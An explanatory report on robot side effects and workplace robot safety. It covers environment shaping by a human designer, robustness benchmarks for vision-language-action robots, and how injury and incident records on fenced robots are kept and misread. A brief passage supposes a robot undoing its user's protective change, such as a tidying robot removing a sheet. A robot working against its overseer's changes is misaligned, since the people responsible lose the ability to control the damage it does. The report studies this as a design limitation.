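Researchers had also redesigned surroundings for other purposes. According to Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, Randløv changed an agent's environment in 2000 to speed up its learning, and Zhang, Chen and Parkes published a general approach to environment design in 2009. In 2014, Keren, Gal and Karpas applied the idea to goal recognition, which means working out an agent's goal by watching it. If two destinations lie at the end of the same corridor, for instance, an observer can't tell which one a robot is heading for until it reaches the end. A partition down the middle would make the robot choose a side at the start.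 In 2017, Keren, Zilberstein and others changed environments to increase the agent's reward.

### The actor and the designer

The 2021 method has two participants, an actor and a designer. The actor is the robot, which plans for its task and has no information about side effects. The designer is the person who can see the damage and rearrange the room, usually the robot's user. The term does not refer to the engineer who designed the robot.

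The actor plans with a Markov decision process, a model consisting of the situations the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probabilities of each action's outcomes, and the rewards. A policy specifies an action for every situation, and the actor computes the policy with the highest expected reward. In the box example, this policy should get the box to its destination soonest.

The robot and the designer share a map of the room and sample paths the robot takes under its policy. The designer uses these paths to infer what the robot does in each place, then adds up the penalties for the damage. The designer doesn't need access to the robot's software.

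The designer also has a list of possible changes, each with a cost in the same units as the penalties. The utility of a change is

*U* = (*N*<sub>before</sub> − *N*<sub>after</sub>) − *C*

where *N* is the total penalty for side effects and *C* is the cost of the change. The calculation assumes that the robot keeps its current policy.

Two limits control the search. The designer's tolerance, *δ*<sub>D</sub>, is the penalty the designer will put up with, so there is no need for a change unless the penalty is higher. The actor's allowed loss, *δ*<sub>A</sub>, is how much worse the robot may do at its task after the change. If *V* is its expected reward for the task, the change must satisfy

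*V*<sub>before</sub> − *V*<sub>after</sub> ≤ *δ*<sub>A</sub>

If the allowed loss is zero, the designer may only make changes that don't slow the robot down, so the task takes priority over reducing side effects. A robot cell is designed with the opposite priority, since opening the gate stops the arm even if this disrupts production.

### A box, a rug and a sheet

Suppose the rug covers nine cells of a grid and the robot pushes the box across three of them. At a penalty of 5 per cell crossed, one trip has a penalty of 15. In Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's simulation, a protective sheet costs 0.2 per cell of rug, and removing the rug costs 0.4 per cell.

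| Change | Cost | Penalty afterwards | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Cover the rug with a sheet | 1.8 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Remove the rug | 3.6 | 0 | 11.4 |

Both changes prevent all the damage, but the sheet costs less, so it is the better choice. That result depends on the penalty assigned to dirtying the rug. If each dirty cell counted as only 0.5, the total penalty would be 1.5, and the sheet wouldn't be worth laying for a single trip. The designer may spread the cost over repeated trips, however, and the sheet would then be worth laying for two or more.

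The algorithm searches for a good change as follows.

1. The robot plans for the original room and provides sample paths.
2. The designer estimates the penalty from the paths and records the layout if its penalty is the lowest so far.
3. If the penalty is within the designer's tolerance, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, the designer picks the untried change with the highest utility. If making no change has the highest utility, the search ends.
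5. The robot replans for the original room with only that change. If it can do the task within its allowed loss, it provides new paths. If it can't, the designer discards the change. The search then goes back to step 2.

The search also ends when the designer has tried every change on the list and then uses the recorded layout. If the list is long, the designer can limit how many changes to test and drop the more expensive of any two that would produce similar rooms.

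For the rug, the designer tries the sheet first. The robot's route stays the same and the new penalty is zero, so the search ends. A barrier might also bring the penalty to zero, but if it lengthened the robot's route and the allowed loss was zero, the designer would have to remove it.

### Why covering the rug is safer than moving it

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein define four properties that a change can have:

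- An admissible change lets the robot do its task within the allowed loss and doesn't increase the side effects.
- A proper change is admissible and also brings the penalty within the designer's tolerance.
- A robust change keeps the penalty within tolerance for every policy that the robot could use within its allowed loss.
- A policy-preserving change leaves the robot's policy as it was.

The algorithm guarantees only an admissible result, which is a weak guarantee because leaving the room unchanged is also admissible. It can't guarantee a proper result because the list may contain nothing good enough, or the good changes may not prevent enough damage to justify making them.

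If the owner moves the rug to a part of the room that the robot doesn't cross, the change is policy-preserving and admissible, and it brings the current penalty to zero. But it isn't robust, because the robot could take a different route, perhaps after a software update, and cross the rug there. A sheet over the whole rug protects it on every route. For much the same reason, a fence around a robot arm has to enclose more than the arm's programmed path.

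The utility formula doesn't capture this difference, because it includes only the damage under the current policy. If moving the rug also cost 1.8, it would have the same utility as the sheet. Covering only the three cells that the robot crosses would cost 0.6 and have a utility of 14.4, which is better than covering the whole rug, but the robot could dirty the rest of the rug if its path changed slightly. A designer who wants lasting protection therefore has to check robustness separately or leave fragile changes off the list.

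### When the robot can see the sheet

A change is certain to preserve the policy if it affects only features of the room that the policy doesn't depend on. If the relevant features stay the same, a planner that always finds the best policy and breaks ties the same way will find the same policy again. The simulated robot's model contains only its position and whether it is pushing the box, so putting a sheet on the rug can't affect its plan.

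Many newer robots instead use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. A sheet changes what the camera sees, so the proof no longer guarantees that the robot will behave as before.

*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 learned policies of this and related kinds on 8,000 pairs of simulated runs. Both runs in a pair began with the same actions, and the researchers then changed the scene in one of them. Success rates fell by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points overall. Moving the target object or its destination lowered them by 21.2 to 52.4 points, and changing appearance and clutter lowered them by 1.2 to 16.2 points.

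This is only indirect evidence about shaping, because an owner would normally lay the sheet before the robot started. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested its own policy in scenes that were already different when the robot started, and found a similar pattern. New backgrounds lowered the policy's score by 1.1 points and new lighting by 1.6, while new object layouts lowered it by 21.3. The scenes came from *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark whose variations include new textures for floors and tables.

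Researchers disagree about how much backgrounds matter. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) cites earlier findings that these models can be brittle when the background changes, and reduces the problem by directing the policy to the relevant objects. *RoboChallenge* (2025) reports that background changes made little difference in its tests, but its experiment to confirm this was small and used manually altered images.

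For this kind of robot, then, a sheet is probably less disruptive than moving the objects it has to handle, but the owner should watch the robot again after either change. The algorithm already requires this, because the designer sees new paths after each accepted change. The benchmarks also measure whether the robot finishes its task, not whether it does damage. A robot that fails to pick up a cup may leave everything else alone or knock over a vase.

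### Boxes and potholes in simulation

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein tested their method in two simulated settings. In one, a robot pushes a box across a 15-by-15 grid, and each action has a 10% chance of making it slide to the right. Pushing the box over the rug or knocking over a vase has a penalty of 5. The designer can choose from 24 changes, and both the allowed loss and the tolerance are zero.

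After seeing at most five sample paths, the designer could choose a policy-preserving change that avoided the side effects. This worked even in rooms where the robot had no route that avoided them. Limiting the designer to three changes worked about as well as allowing all 24, and halved the number of layouts to test.

The researchers compared shaping the surroundings against human feedback, in which a person approved or disapproved of the robot's actions and the robot stopped using the disapproved ones. Feedback alone achieved almost nothing, because the robot often replaced a bad action with one that was just as bad. The robot did better when it also learned to predict which other actions the person would disapprove of.

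This comparison favors shaping because the robot's model left out the rug. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), robots whose models included the floor surface learned from feedback much more successfully. Feedback is therefore a reasonable choice if the robot can represent what it is damaging and the user can change its policy. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cites the shaping paper but reduces side effects by having the robot learn from people.

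In the other simulation, cars cross a 25-by-15 grid with potholes. Each move costs a car 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving fast through a shallow pothole gives the passenger a bumpy ride, with a penalty of 2, and driving fast through a deep one may damage the car, with a penalty of 5. The designer is a road authority, which can fill potholes for 2 each or lower a zone's speed limit for 0.5 per pothole. Filling potholes leaves the cars' policies unchanged, whereas lowering the limit removes one of their actions.

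With several cars, the authority adds up the reduction in penalties for all of them and subtracts the cost once. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein suggest that it may be best to lower the speed limit on a rarely used road and fill the potholes on a busy one. But at the simulation's prices, if both measures remove the same penalties, lowering the speed limit is cheaper by 1.5 per pothole, whether one car uses the road or 300 do.

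The allowed loss can change the choice from setting a speed limit to filling the potholes. If a car's fastest journey is 20 moves and its allowed loss is 25%, it can make at most five of those moves slowly. If the slow zone is longer than that and the car can't drive round it, the authority has to fill the potholes. Delays within the allowed loss don't count as a drawback of the speed limit, however many drivers they affect.

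The researchers varied the number of cars from 10 to 300, using 100 sample paths for each car. Shaping substantially reduced the side effects as the number of cars grew. With fewer cars, feedback sometimes did about as well as shaping. But a person has to give feedback to each car separately, whereas no car needs to learn to avoid a pothole once the authority has filled it. The simulation allowed up to 500 items of feedback per car, so 300 cars could require 150,000.

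Saisubramanian and colleagues report that, with a single car, the authority avoided all side effects after ten sample paths if it could test every change, but some remained if it could test only four. With 300 cars, testing only four changes cut the average computing time from 752 to 491 seconds, a difference that hardly matters for a decision about roads.

In these simulations, a program stood in for the designer and had exact figures for every penalty and cost. The results show that the algorithm works when those figures are correct, but a householder would have to estimate them.

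### Would people rearrange their homes?

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They invited 300 people over 30 and analyzed 180 valid answers for each of two cases, a household robot and a self-driving car. For the robot, 74.45% were willing to protect a surface with a sheet, and for the car, 92.5% were willing to make the proposed change.

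The second figure concerns a proposal to install a sensor that detects potholes and limits the car's speed. This would change the car, not the road, so it is not really environment shaping. In the order of machine safety measures, it is closer to safer design. The survey therefore supports environment shaping mainly through the answers about the sheet.

Willingness also fell when people had to pay. Of those willing to use the sheet, 64.39% would buy it for $10 if the manufacturer didn't provide it, which is about 48% of all respondents. Many may not have thought the damage worth preventing, since 76.66% said they would tolerate side effects such as a cleaning robot spraying water on a wall. Respondents were also answering about imaginary robots, and agreeing to lay a sheet is easier than keeping it in place for a year.

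### Injuries, short lists and unseen routes

The method assumes that side effects are unwelcome but not safety-critical. This is essential because it puts the task first and lets the designer trade damage against the cost of changing the surroundings. If running over someone's foot had a penalty of 5 and moving a walkway had a cost of 6, the algorithm would not move the walkway. A much larger penalty would change that result, but the designer would still learn about the danger by watching the robot, possibly after it had hurt someone.

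Saisubramanian and colleagues accept that a robot with safety-critical side effects would be expected to put safety ahead of its task. They also think such side effects can justify taking a robot out of service to change its software, a step that shaping the environment is meant to avoid.

Rearranging a room can still protect people if someone assesses the danger first. If a plant moves a robot arm away from a wall, for example, the arm can no longer trap anyone there, so the same movement does less harm.

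Another assumption is that the designer has a finite list of possible changes. This is realistic for a living room, but the algorithm can only suggest changes on the list. It also tests each entry separately against the original room. If the robot both dirties a rug and knocks over a vase, the list needs a single entry that combines covering the rug with moving the vase. Ten independent changes can be combined in 1,023 ways, so somebody has to choose which combinations to include. That person also has to leave out changes that the user lacks the skill to make.

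The designer must also see representative paths. Suppose a robot crosses the rug on one trip in 20, and the trips are independent. There is a 77% chance that none of five sample paths crosses the rug, but less than a 1% chance that none of 100 does. The five paths that were enough in the box simulation may be far too few for a robot that behaves less regularly. More paths don't help with damage that the designer fails to notice, such as scratches under a sofa.

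Finally, the method assumes that the robot doesn't work against the change. The robot and the designer have separate objectives, and the robot replans for its own task in the new layout. A robot that only pushes boxes has no reason to remove the sheet, but a tidying robot might put it in a cupboard, because its task is to clear the floor. A robot can undo a change this way without a hostile goal if its task depends on something the designer changed. The designer may only need to fix the sheet to the floor, but has to watch the robot for long enough to find out.

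A change that works for one robot can cause problems for other machines and people in the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues warn that permanent changes may interfere with the robot's future tasks or create new side effects, and that even temporary changes may affect other machines. A plastic sheet that keeps a rug clean can also make someone slip, and the algorithm accounts for that risk only if the designer has included it.

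## What counts as an incident, and who records it

Safety regulators seldom get to watch robots at work, so most of what they know about fences and gates comes from reports that somebody files after an accident. An incident is an event that a particular reporting system requires someone to record. Each system has its own rule about which accidents count, so the same event can be an incident in one system and not in another.

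### Five events at one gate

Suppose a casting jams and the operator, who is in a hurry, opens the gate without stopping the robot arm first. The interlock stops the arm and nobody gets hurt. This is one of five kinds of event that can involve the same gate:

- A weak safeguard is one that would fail if somebody needed it. For example, the gate switch has stuck, so the arm would keep moving with the gate open. Only a test or an inspection would reveal this.
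- A demand is an occasion when a safeguard has to work. The operator opens the gate while the arm is running, and the interlock has to stop it.
- A near miss is an event that could have caused harm and did not. The operator walks in past the stuck switch and the arm swings by his shoulder.
- An injury occurs if the arm hits him and he survives.
- A death occurs if the blow kills him.

Opening the gate placed a demand on the interlock, and the interlock met it. Some plants would also call this a near miss, since the operator would have been in danger if the interlock had failed. Keeping the two categories separate is better, because a met demand is evidence that the safeguard works, whereas in a near miss the person escapes through luck or quick reactions.

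The plant is the most likely to have a record of the opened gate. The cell's safety controller may log the stop, or the operator may mention it in a shift report, but usually nobody outside the company sees either. Some regulators also record events in which nobody was hurt. Western Australia's mining regulator, for example, has a record of the driverless drill rig that stopped about 15 m from a manned drill. The main American sources on robot accidents include only events in which someone was injured or killed.

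### Severe injuries: a finger but not a rib

Since January 2015, employers under federal OSHA have had to report any work-related amputation, loss of an eye or admission to hospital within 24 hours. OSHA received 70,206 of these reports in the first seven years, according to its *Severe Injury Report*. Employers must report a death within eight hours (Gomes, Parasram and colleagues, 2023, *Time series, seasonality and trend evaluation of 7 years (2015–2021)*), and OSHA records deaths in a separate database.

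The opened gate is far below this threshold, but so are some painful injuries. If the arm cracks an operator's rib and the emergency department sends him home that evening, his employer does not have to report it. Nor does the employer have to report it if he goes home with a headache and a hospital admits him two days later, because an admission counts only if it happens within 24 hours of the accident. Yet OSHA's *2022 & 2023 Summary of Severe Injury Reports* includes a worker who lost a finger while moving a cafeteria chair. The threshold depends on the person's injury, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the machine was.

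The public data cover only about half of US workers, mainly because they leave out most employers in states that run their own safety programs. One of those states is Michigan, where Robert Williams died and where a large car industry uses many robots. Studies of robot injuries that use these data, such as *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), which examined 77 accidents, therefore miss most cases from one of the states likely to have the most.

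Employers also fail to report many injuries that meet the threshold. OSHA says its totals are significantly too low. Gomes and colleagues cite a state study of amputations, which found that employers had reported fewer than half of them in the 17 months after the rule took effect. According to OSHA, no employer reported the loss of an eye from 2015 through 2023. OSHA's data cover half the American workforce, so some workers probably did lose an eye, and their employers probably reported the injury as a hospital admission or not at all.

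OSHA codes each report by event type, injury source and body part, but has no code for the condition of a guard. A reader learns about the guard only if the short description mentions it, as in the report of a worker whose glove caught in an "unguarded conveyor". Even then, the reader may not be able to tell whether somebody had removed the guard or the employer had never fitted one.

### Deaths: 41 or 61

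The Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics runs with the states, has a clearer threshold because it covers only deaths from injuries at work. Its staff combine death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files, so they do not depend on employers to report. They usually want at least two documents to confirm that a death was work-related. They are therefore unlikely to miss a death at a robot cell, but researchers may have trouble finding it in the data because the census had no separate code for robots.

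*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths. Layne, a researcher at the workplace-safety research agency NIOSH, searched descriptions of deaths for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the results to check that a robot had been involved. He thinks the search may have missed some deaths, for example if a description used "manipulator" instead of "robot".

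Stationary robots were involved in 34 of the 41 deaths, or 83%. Most of the deaths seem to have involved traditional industrial robots. These were common throughout the period, while mobile robots spread later, so the higher share doesn't mean that a stationary robot is more dangerous than a mobile one.

Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in accidents. The descriptions mention maintenance in 42% of the deaths up to 2004 and 73% of the later ones, but more detailed descriptions could explain much of this increase. The share of descriptions that named the type of robot also rose, from 53% to 91%, and from 2011 census staff had much more space to write.

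Only ten of the descriptions (24%) mention a robot cell, cage or light curtain. The other 31 workers may have died at robots that had no barrier, or the descriptions may have omitted it. Layne treats such figures as minimums. Descriptions that mention a cage don't necessarily establish whether its gate was working.

When NIOSH (2017) announced its new robotics research center, it said its researchers had identified 61 robot deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne's later study covers two more years but has 20 fewer deaths. The 61 also came from the census, according to the trade publication ISHN's *NIOSH announces new robotics research center* (2017), so the data source does not explain the difference. NIOSH's announcement gives no method, and Layne does not mention the earlier count.

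Stricter checking could plausibly explain the difference, but this is only a guess. Layne excluded deaths whose description mentioned a robot only as part of the worker's usual job. Keyword searches do bring up irrelevant cases. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" include an employee who died of natural causes. The two counts may also have used different definitions of a robot. NIOSH's current overview, *Robotics in the Workplace*, gives only the figure of 41, which is the better one to use because Layne explains how he reached it.

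Sources disagree about which robot-related death was the first in the United States. Layne dates it to 1979, the year Williams died. CDC (1985), a report from the US public health agency, described a later case as the first documented one, based on the information NIOSH had. The 1985 investigators may not have known about Williams, or may not have counted a vehicle that fetched parts from a rack as a robot.

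### What counted as collaborative in Ohio

Workers' compensation has a much lower threshold, since a cut that needs stitches can lead to a claim. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,076 robot-related claims at the state insurer. In 85% of them, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than a week of work.

Many of these claims had little to do with a moving robot. About a fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts, and another tenth were for slips, trips and falls. The robot had no power in 202 claims. A fence that keeps people away from a moving arm would do little to prevent most of these injuries.

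Suresh and colleagues classified 75.7% of the claims as involving collaborative applications, but their method does not show that three-quarters of the injuries involved robots designed to work beside people without a fence. Two reviewers judged each claim from a description of one to three sentences, and a third helped settle disagreements. They counted applications such as assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding as collaborative. Ordinary fenced robots also do all of these jobs, and welders and similar workers were the largest occupational group among the claimants.

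The dates are another reason for doubt. Manufacturing had 68 claims in 2001 and 23 in 2020, so a large share of the claims came from the early years. Robots designed to share a workspace with people were barely on sale before the late 2000s, and Suresh and colleagues date the safety standards for collaborative applications to 2012 and 2016. Many of the 815 "collaborative" claims probably involved conventional robots that somebody was loading, cleaning or repairing.

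The study's abstract also says that these workers shared a workspace with the robot. But the reviewers could confirm that the robot had no cage in only 336 claims, at most 41% of the 815. The robot was caged in another 150, and the reviewers could not tell in the remaining 590, or 54.8% of all claims.

The state insurer also doesn't cover most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, so some of the biggest users of robots may be missing. Fewer than 40% of eligible workers apply for compensation, according to an OSHA estimate cited by Gomes and colleagues. Suresh and colleagues point out that workers may fear retaliation or not understand the system.

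### Crashes, AI incidents and news reports

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave them five days instead of one to report more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless vehicles monthly, but now only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A robotaxi's minor collision with a chain across a driveway might therefore no longer appear in the data, even though collisions with chains and gates led to Waymo's recall.

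The nearest equivalent of the opened gate is a robotaxi that brakes in time for a child. The company has nothing to report because there was no crash. For crashes, the reporting form has a field for whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, the conditions for which its maker designed it. That is useful information about a boundary, but companies have often claimed that it is confidential, which keeps it out of the published data.

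The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The general deadline is 15 days after the maker learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, so in practice the duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The opened gate would not count, because nobody was harmed and because an ordinary interlock is not an AI system.

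Public databases define incidents more loosely. The AI Incident Database, which editors compile largely from news reports, accepts events that nearly caused harm. But the opened gate would almost certainly not appear there either, because a jammed casting and a successful stop are not news. Reporters are more likely to cover strange or frightening failures than routine ones, so the database is useful for finding kinds of failure but poor for estimating how common they are.

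| Record | Least serious event it normally includes | Would it include the opened gate? | Does it give the state of the barrier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal severe injury reports | Amputation, eye loss or hospital admission | No | Only if the description mentions it |
| Census of fatal injuries | Death | No | Only if the description mentions it |
| Ohio compensation claims | Injury that leads to a claim | No | Unknown in over half of the robot claims |
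| US automated-vehicle reports | Crash above the damage threshold | No | It asks about the design domain |
| EU serious-incident reports | Serious harm | No | Possibly, through the maker's investigation |
| AI Incident Database | Near harm | Almost certainly not | Only if the source mentions it |
| A plant's own log of safety stops | Demand | Yes | Yes, if it logs the gate switch |

### Why a count cannot show that a fence works

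Even a complete list of injuries would not establish how well fences protect people. The number of injuries also depends on exposure, meaning how many people work near robots, for how long, and how often they rely on the fence. For an interlocked gate, the expected number of injuries is

*N* = *D* × *p* × *h*

where *D* is the number of demands, *p* is the probability that the interlock fails on a demand, and *h* is the probability that such a failure injures someone. Suppose *h* is one in ten. A plant with 10,000 demands and an interlock that fails once in 1,000 would expect one injury. So would a plant with 100 demands and an interlock that fails once in ten. The second interlock is 100 times worse, but the injury counts would not reveal it.

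The Ohio figures illustrate the same problem. Excluding claims where the cage status is unknown, 150 involved a caged robot and 336 an uncaged one. Suppose 80% of Ohio's robots had cages. Uncaged robots would then have led to about nine times as many claims per robot as caged ones, and cages would look very effective. If only 20% had cages, caged robots would have led to about 1.8 times as many claims per robot as uncaged ones. The claims data do not include the number of robots of each kind, so they are compatible with either conclusion.

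Knowing the number of robots would help in comparing fenced robots with unfenced ones, but it would not be enough. Plants put their heaviest and fastest robots behind fences, so a fenced robot could have a worse record than a small unfenced one even if its fence prevented most accidents. A fair comparison would also need similar robots doing similar work, and a count of how often people came near them.

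A slide headed "Traditional robots have a good safety record" in Carr's *Robotics research in other industries* (2023) cites the 41 deaths that Layne counted over 26 years. The heading may be right, since that is fewer than two deaths a year. But the slide gives no figure for exposure, so the low count could instead mean that few people go near robots.

Trends have the same weakness. Suresh and colleagues found that robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the 20 years. They suggest that new safety standards may have helped, which is plausible, especially since the use of robots was growing. But they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers, so they could not calculate rates. Claims would also fall if large manufacturers closed or began to insure themselves.

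Counts can sometimes show the effect of a barrier if exposure stays roughly the same. Suicides at Seoul's stations fell by 89% after the stations installed platform doors. Passenger numbers are unlikely to have fallen by anything like that much, so the doors are a much better explanation. A factory could make a similar comparison before and after it fits a gate, but deaths at any one factory are so rare that it would have to count something more common.

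### Counting demands and checking controls

Disasters are also rare at oil refineries and chemical plants, and some of these sites count how often their safeguards have to act. The American Petroleum Institute's Recommended Practice 754 sorts safety indicators into four tiers. The top two cover leaks and other releases, separated by severity. The third includes demands on safety systems, such as a rise in pressure that opens a relief valve, and the fourth covers routine work such as inspecting safety equipment on time.

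On this approach, the opened gate would be worth recording even though everything worked. One such stop a year is probably a mistake, but four a day means the operators are using the gate as a stop button, and their safety depends on one interlock working about 1,000 times a year. The plant could then find out why castings jam so often, or fit a lock that keeps the gate shut until the arm has stopped.

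A log of demands can also be used to estimate reliability. If an interlock works 300 times out of 300, its probability of failing on any one occasion is probably below 1%, because an interlock with a 1% failure rate would work 300 times in a row only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the interlock has not deteriorated and that somebody would have noticed a failure. Injury records can't be used for this estimate because they leave out the successes.

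But the number of demands can also be low because people are bypassing the safeguards. If someone tapes down the gate switch, the log will have no more stops, just as if everyone had started following the procedure. A person who climbs over the fence doesn't open the gate, so that isn't logged either. And if managers punish people for every stop, workers have a reason to defeat the switch. The plant therefore also has to check the safeguards directly.

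Mining companies have a method for this called critical control management. A critical control is a measure whose failure would greatly increase the risk of a serious accident, even with the other measures in place. The company specifies what the control has to do, makes someone responsible for it, and regularly checks that it works as specified. Keeping people and vehicles apart is one such control in New South Wales mines.

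For the casting cell, the check could be fairly simple. With nobody inside, a technician opens the gate while the arm is running at full speed, confirms that it stops, and measures how long it takes. The technician also looks for missing panels and signs of tampering with the switch. This check could detect worn brakes, and it could detect a stuck switch before anyone relies on it, which is impossible with any of the injury records.

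Infrequent checks provide little evidence about rare failures. Testing one gate monthly would take 25 years to produce 300 results, although a company with 25 identical gates could collect as many in a year. A technician can also easily tick the box without opening the gate, which leaves the same record as a real test, so it helps if the safety controller logs the stop independently.

Both methods work best where the safeguard has a clear job, such as a gate that has to stop the arm in time. A demand is harder to define for a robotaxi, which has to respond to other people almost continuously. California has required companies testing automated cars to report how often the automated system disengaged or a safety driver took over, along with the miles driven. But the number of takeovers depended partly on how cautious the driver was and how difficult the streets were, so a company with fewer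 takeovers did not necessarily have a safer car.

### From a death to a recommendation

A 2015 death at a water bottling company in Washington State shows how a record can lead to a recommendation. The company used driverless forklifts that navigated the warehouse with lasers and reflectors. Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues (2019) describe the case in *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*. FACE (Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation) is a program in which NIOSH and some states investigate selected workplace deaths.

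One of the forklifts sounded an alarm because its sensors had detected an obstruction. Investigators believe a 45-year-old dock coordinator went to remove a piece of plastic that had caught on the forks. He did not press the emergency stop, and he was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him. When he removed the plastic, the forklift automatically resumed work, and the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle.

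A table of deaths would list this death as one case involving a mobile robot. The federal severe injury data would not include it, both because the worker died and because Washington runs its own safety program. The most important detail for prevention comes from the investigation, which found that the sensors stopped the forklift as designed but did not keep it stopped while someone was under the forks.

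The state's investigators recommended that employers put the manufacturer's safety requirements into their written procedures, train workers in the hazards, and use refresher training and spot checks to make sure workers follow the rules. The manufacturer already required an emergency stop before anyone removed an obstruction, so this advice addresses a gap between the requirement and practice. But such measures rank low in the usual order of safety measures. A forklift that stayed stopped until someone pressed a restart button outside the danger area would protect even a worker who forgot to press the emergency stop.

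The published account ends with the recommendations and does not report whether the bottling company adopted them or whether the manufacturer changed the automatic restart. FACE investigations are voluntary and anonymous, which may make employers more willing to talk, but the investigators cannot order anyone to change a machine.

OSHA can require a correction. After a severe injury report, it may inspect the workplace, as it did in about a third of cases from 2015 to 2021, or ask the employer to investigate. An employer that investigates must give OSHA its findings and a document, signed by a company official, describing what it has done to fix the problem. The record then includes the corrective action, but the company that had the accident decides what caused it and certifies the fix.

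### Winfield's case for independent investigators

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, argues that accidents involving autonomous systems need the same kind of investigation as plane and train crashes. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2021), a chapter he wrote with colleagues, focuses on social robots, such as those that help older people at home. Winfield and his colleagues expect social robots to have more accidents than industrial robots because they work close to people, while industrial robots mostly work in cages. They argue that using social robots without investigating their accidents would be as irresponsible as flying planes without air accident investigation.

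Part of the reason is that approval before use can't establish that a system will stay safe. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), Winfield points out that current methods of certifying safety assume that the system will not change afterwards. A system that keeps learning changes, so its certificate no longer describes it. He considers certifying learning systems difficult but not impossible, and he wants standards and regulation even if they slow development.

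Many commercial robots avoid this problem because they do not learn after installation. But their makers may still update their software, and investigators would need to know which version was running. Winfield's proposal includes a data recorder for robots, which he calls an ethical black box. It would keep a time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, decided and did, so that investigators would not have to depend on witnesses or on whatever data the maker chose to release.

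Independent investigation matters because the companies involved have a stake in how an incident is described. Fortescue and outside reviewers described the Christmas Creek collision differently, and both descriptions were defensible because the trucks may have followed their programming exactly. An independent investigator could ask the more useful question of why the truck was able to reverse into another when its connection returned.

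A country can spend a year or more investigating a plane crash because crashes are rare and expensive. Nobody could do that for every strained back in the Ohio claims. But the 41 deaths Layne counted come to about 1.6 a year, and a national body could easily investigate that many, along with a selection of near misses. Someone would still have to report the near misses, and companies will be reluctant to if they expect a lawsuit or bad publicity. Aviation partly deals with this by separating the search for causes from the assignment of blame.

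A recorder inside the robot would also miss much of the evidence in this kind of investigation. It might log every command to the casting arm but nothing about a missing fence panel, a taped gate switch or a scanner somebody had moved closer to the arm. Investigators would have to examine the cell before anyone repaired it, and compare it with the layout and stopping distances the plant had approved.

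## How people are hurt despite the fence

A missing fence panel and a taped gate switch can lead to the same injury, but they need different remedies. The plant can replace the panel and consider the problem solved. If it only peels the tape off the switch, someone will probably put it back, because the gate is still as much of a nuisance as before. It therefore helps to sort accidents by how the person came to be in danger:

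- No safeguard: nothing separates the person from the machine, or the barrier has a gap large enough to walk through.
- Authorized entry: someone goes inside to repair, adjust or clean something that nobody can reach from outside.
- Bypass: someone deliberately makes a safeguard ineffective or goes round it.
- A person shut inside: the gate closes and the robot starts while someone is still in the cell.
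- Harm moved elsewhere: a measure prevents one kind of injury but causes or increases another.

The categories overlap. A technician who has permission to enter the cell may first tape the switch so that the arm keeps moving. Any resulting accident involves both an authorized entry and a bypass.

### Severe injuries in the United States

Sanders, Sener and Chen, in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, looked for patterns in the severe injury reports that American employers send to OSHA. They identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 and analyzed the written descriptions in two stages to find out what the worker was doing, what set off the accident and what else contributed. In this kind of analysis, a deductive stage sorts the text into themes chosen beforehand, and an inductive stage adds themes noticed while reading.

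| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Main injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations; fractures to the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures to the legs and feet |

Height probably explains much of the difference in injuries between stationary and mobile robots. An arm on a pedestal works at about the level of a person's hands and head, while many mobile robots are low to the floor. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites an analysis of OSHA data showing that accidents with stationary robots often involve a person being pinched or pinned.

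The reports can't show that robots sever fingers more often than they break them, because employers have to report every amputation but only fractures that put someone in hospital.

Sanders and colleagues conclude that workplaces need guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities, such as a hand. A floor scanner detects only legs, and extra distance from the robot makes up for this. Someone who has to work at a bench within reach of the robot can't keep that distance, so the sensor there has to detect their hands.

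They also recommend that measures for limiting harm after contact focus on finger amputations. This is difficult because a gripper could sever a finger before the arm's sensors registered much force. A gap too narrow for a finger would prevent this without sensors, as would a weaker grip, but a weak grip can't lift castings.

The researchers ask for more structured and detailed descriptions in the reports. A required field for the guard's condition would be a good start, since it would show which workers had no fence and which got past one.

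### Deaths under South Korea's fence rule

South Korea requires employers to put a fence at least 1.8 m high around an industrial robot, or to use a sensing device such as a safety mat where a fence is impractical. Accidents with industrial robots still killed 26 workers from 2014 to 2024, according to figures the newspaper Segye Ilbo published in April 2026. That is an average of 2.4 a year, with no upward trend.

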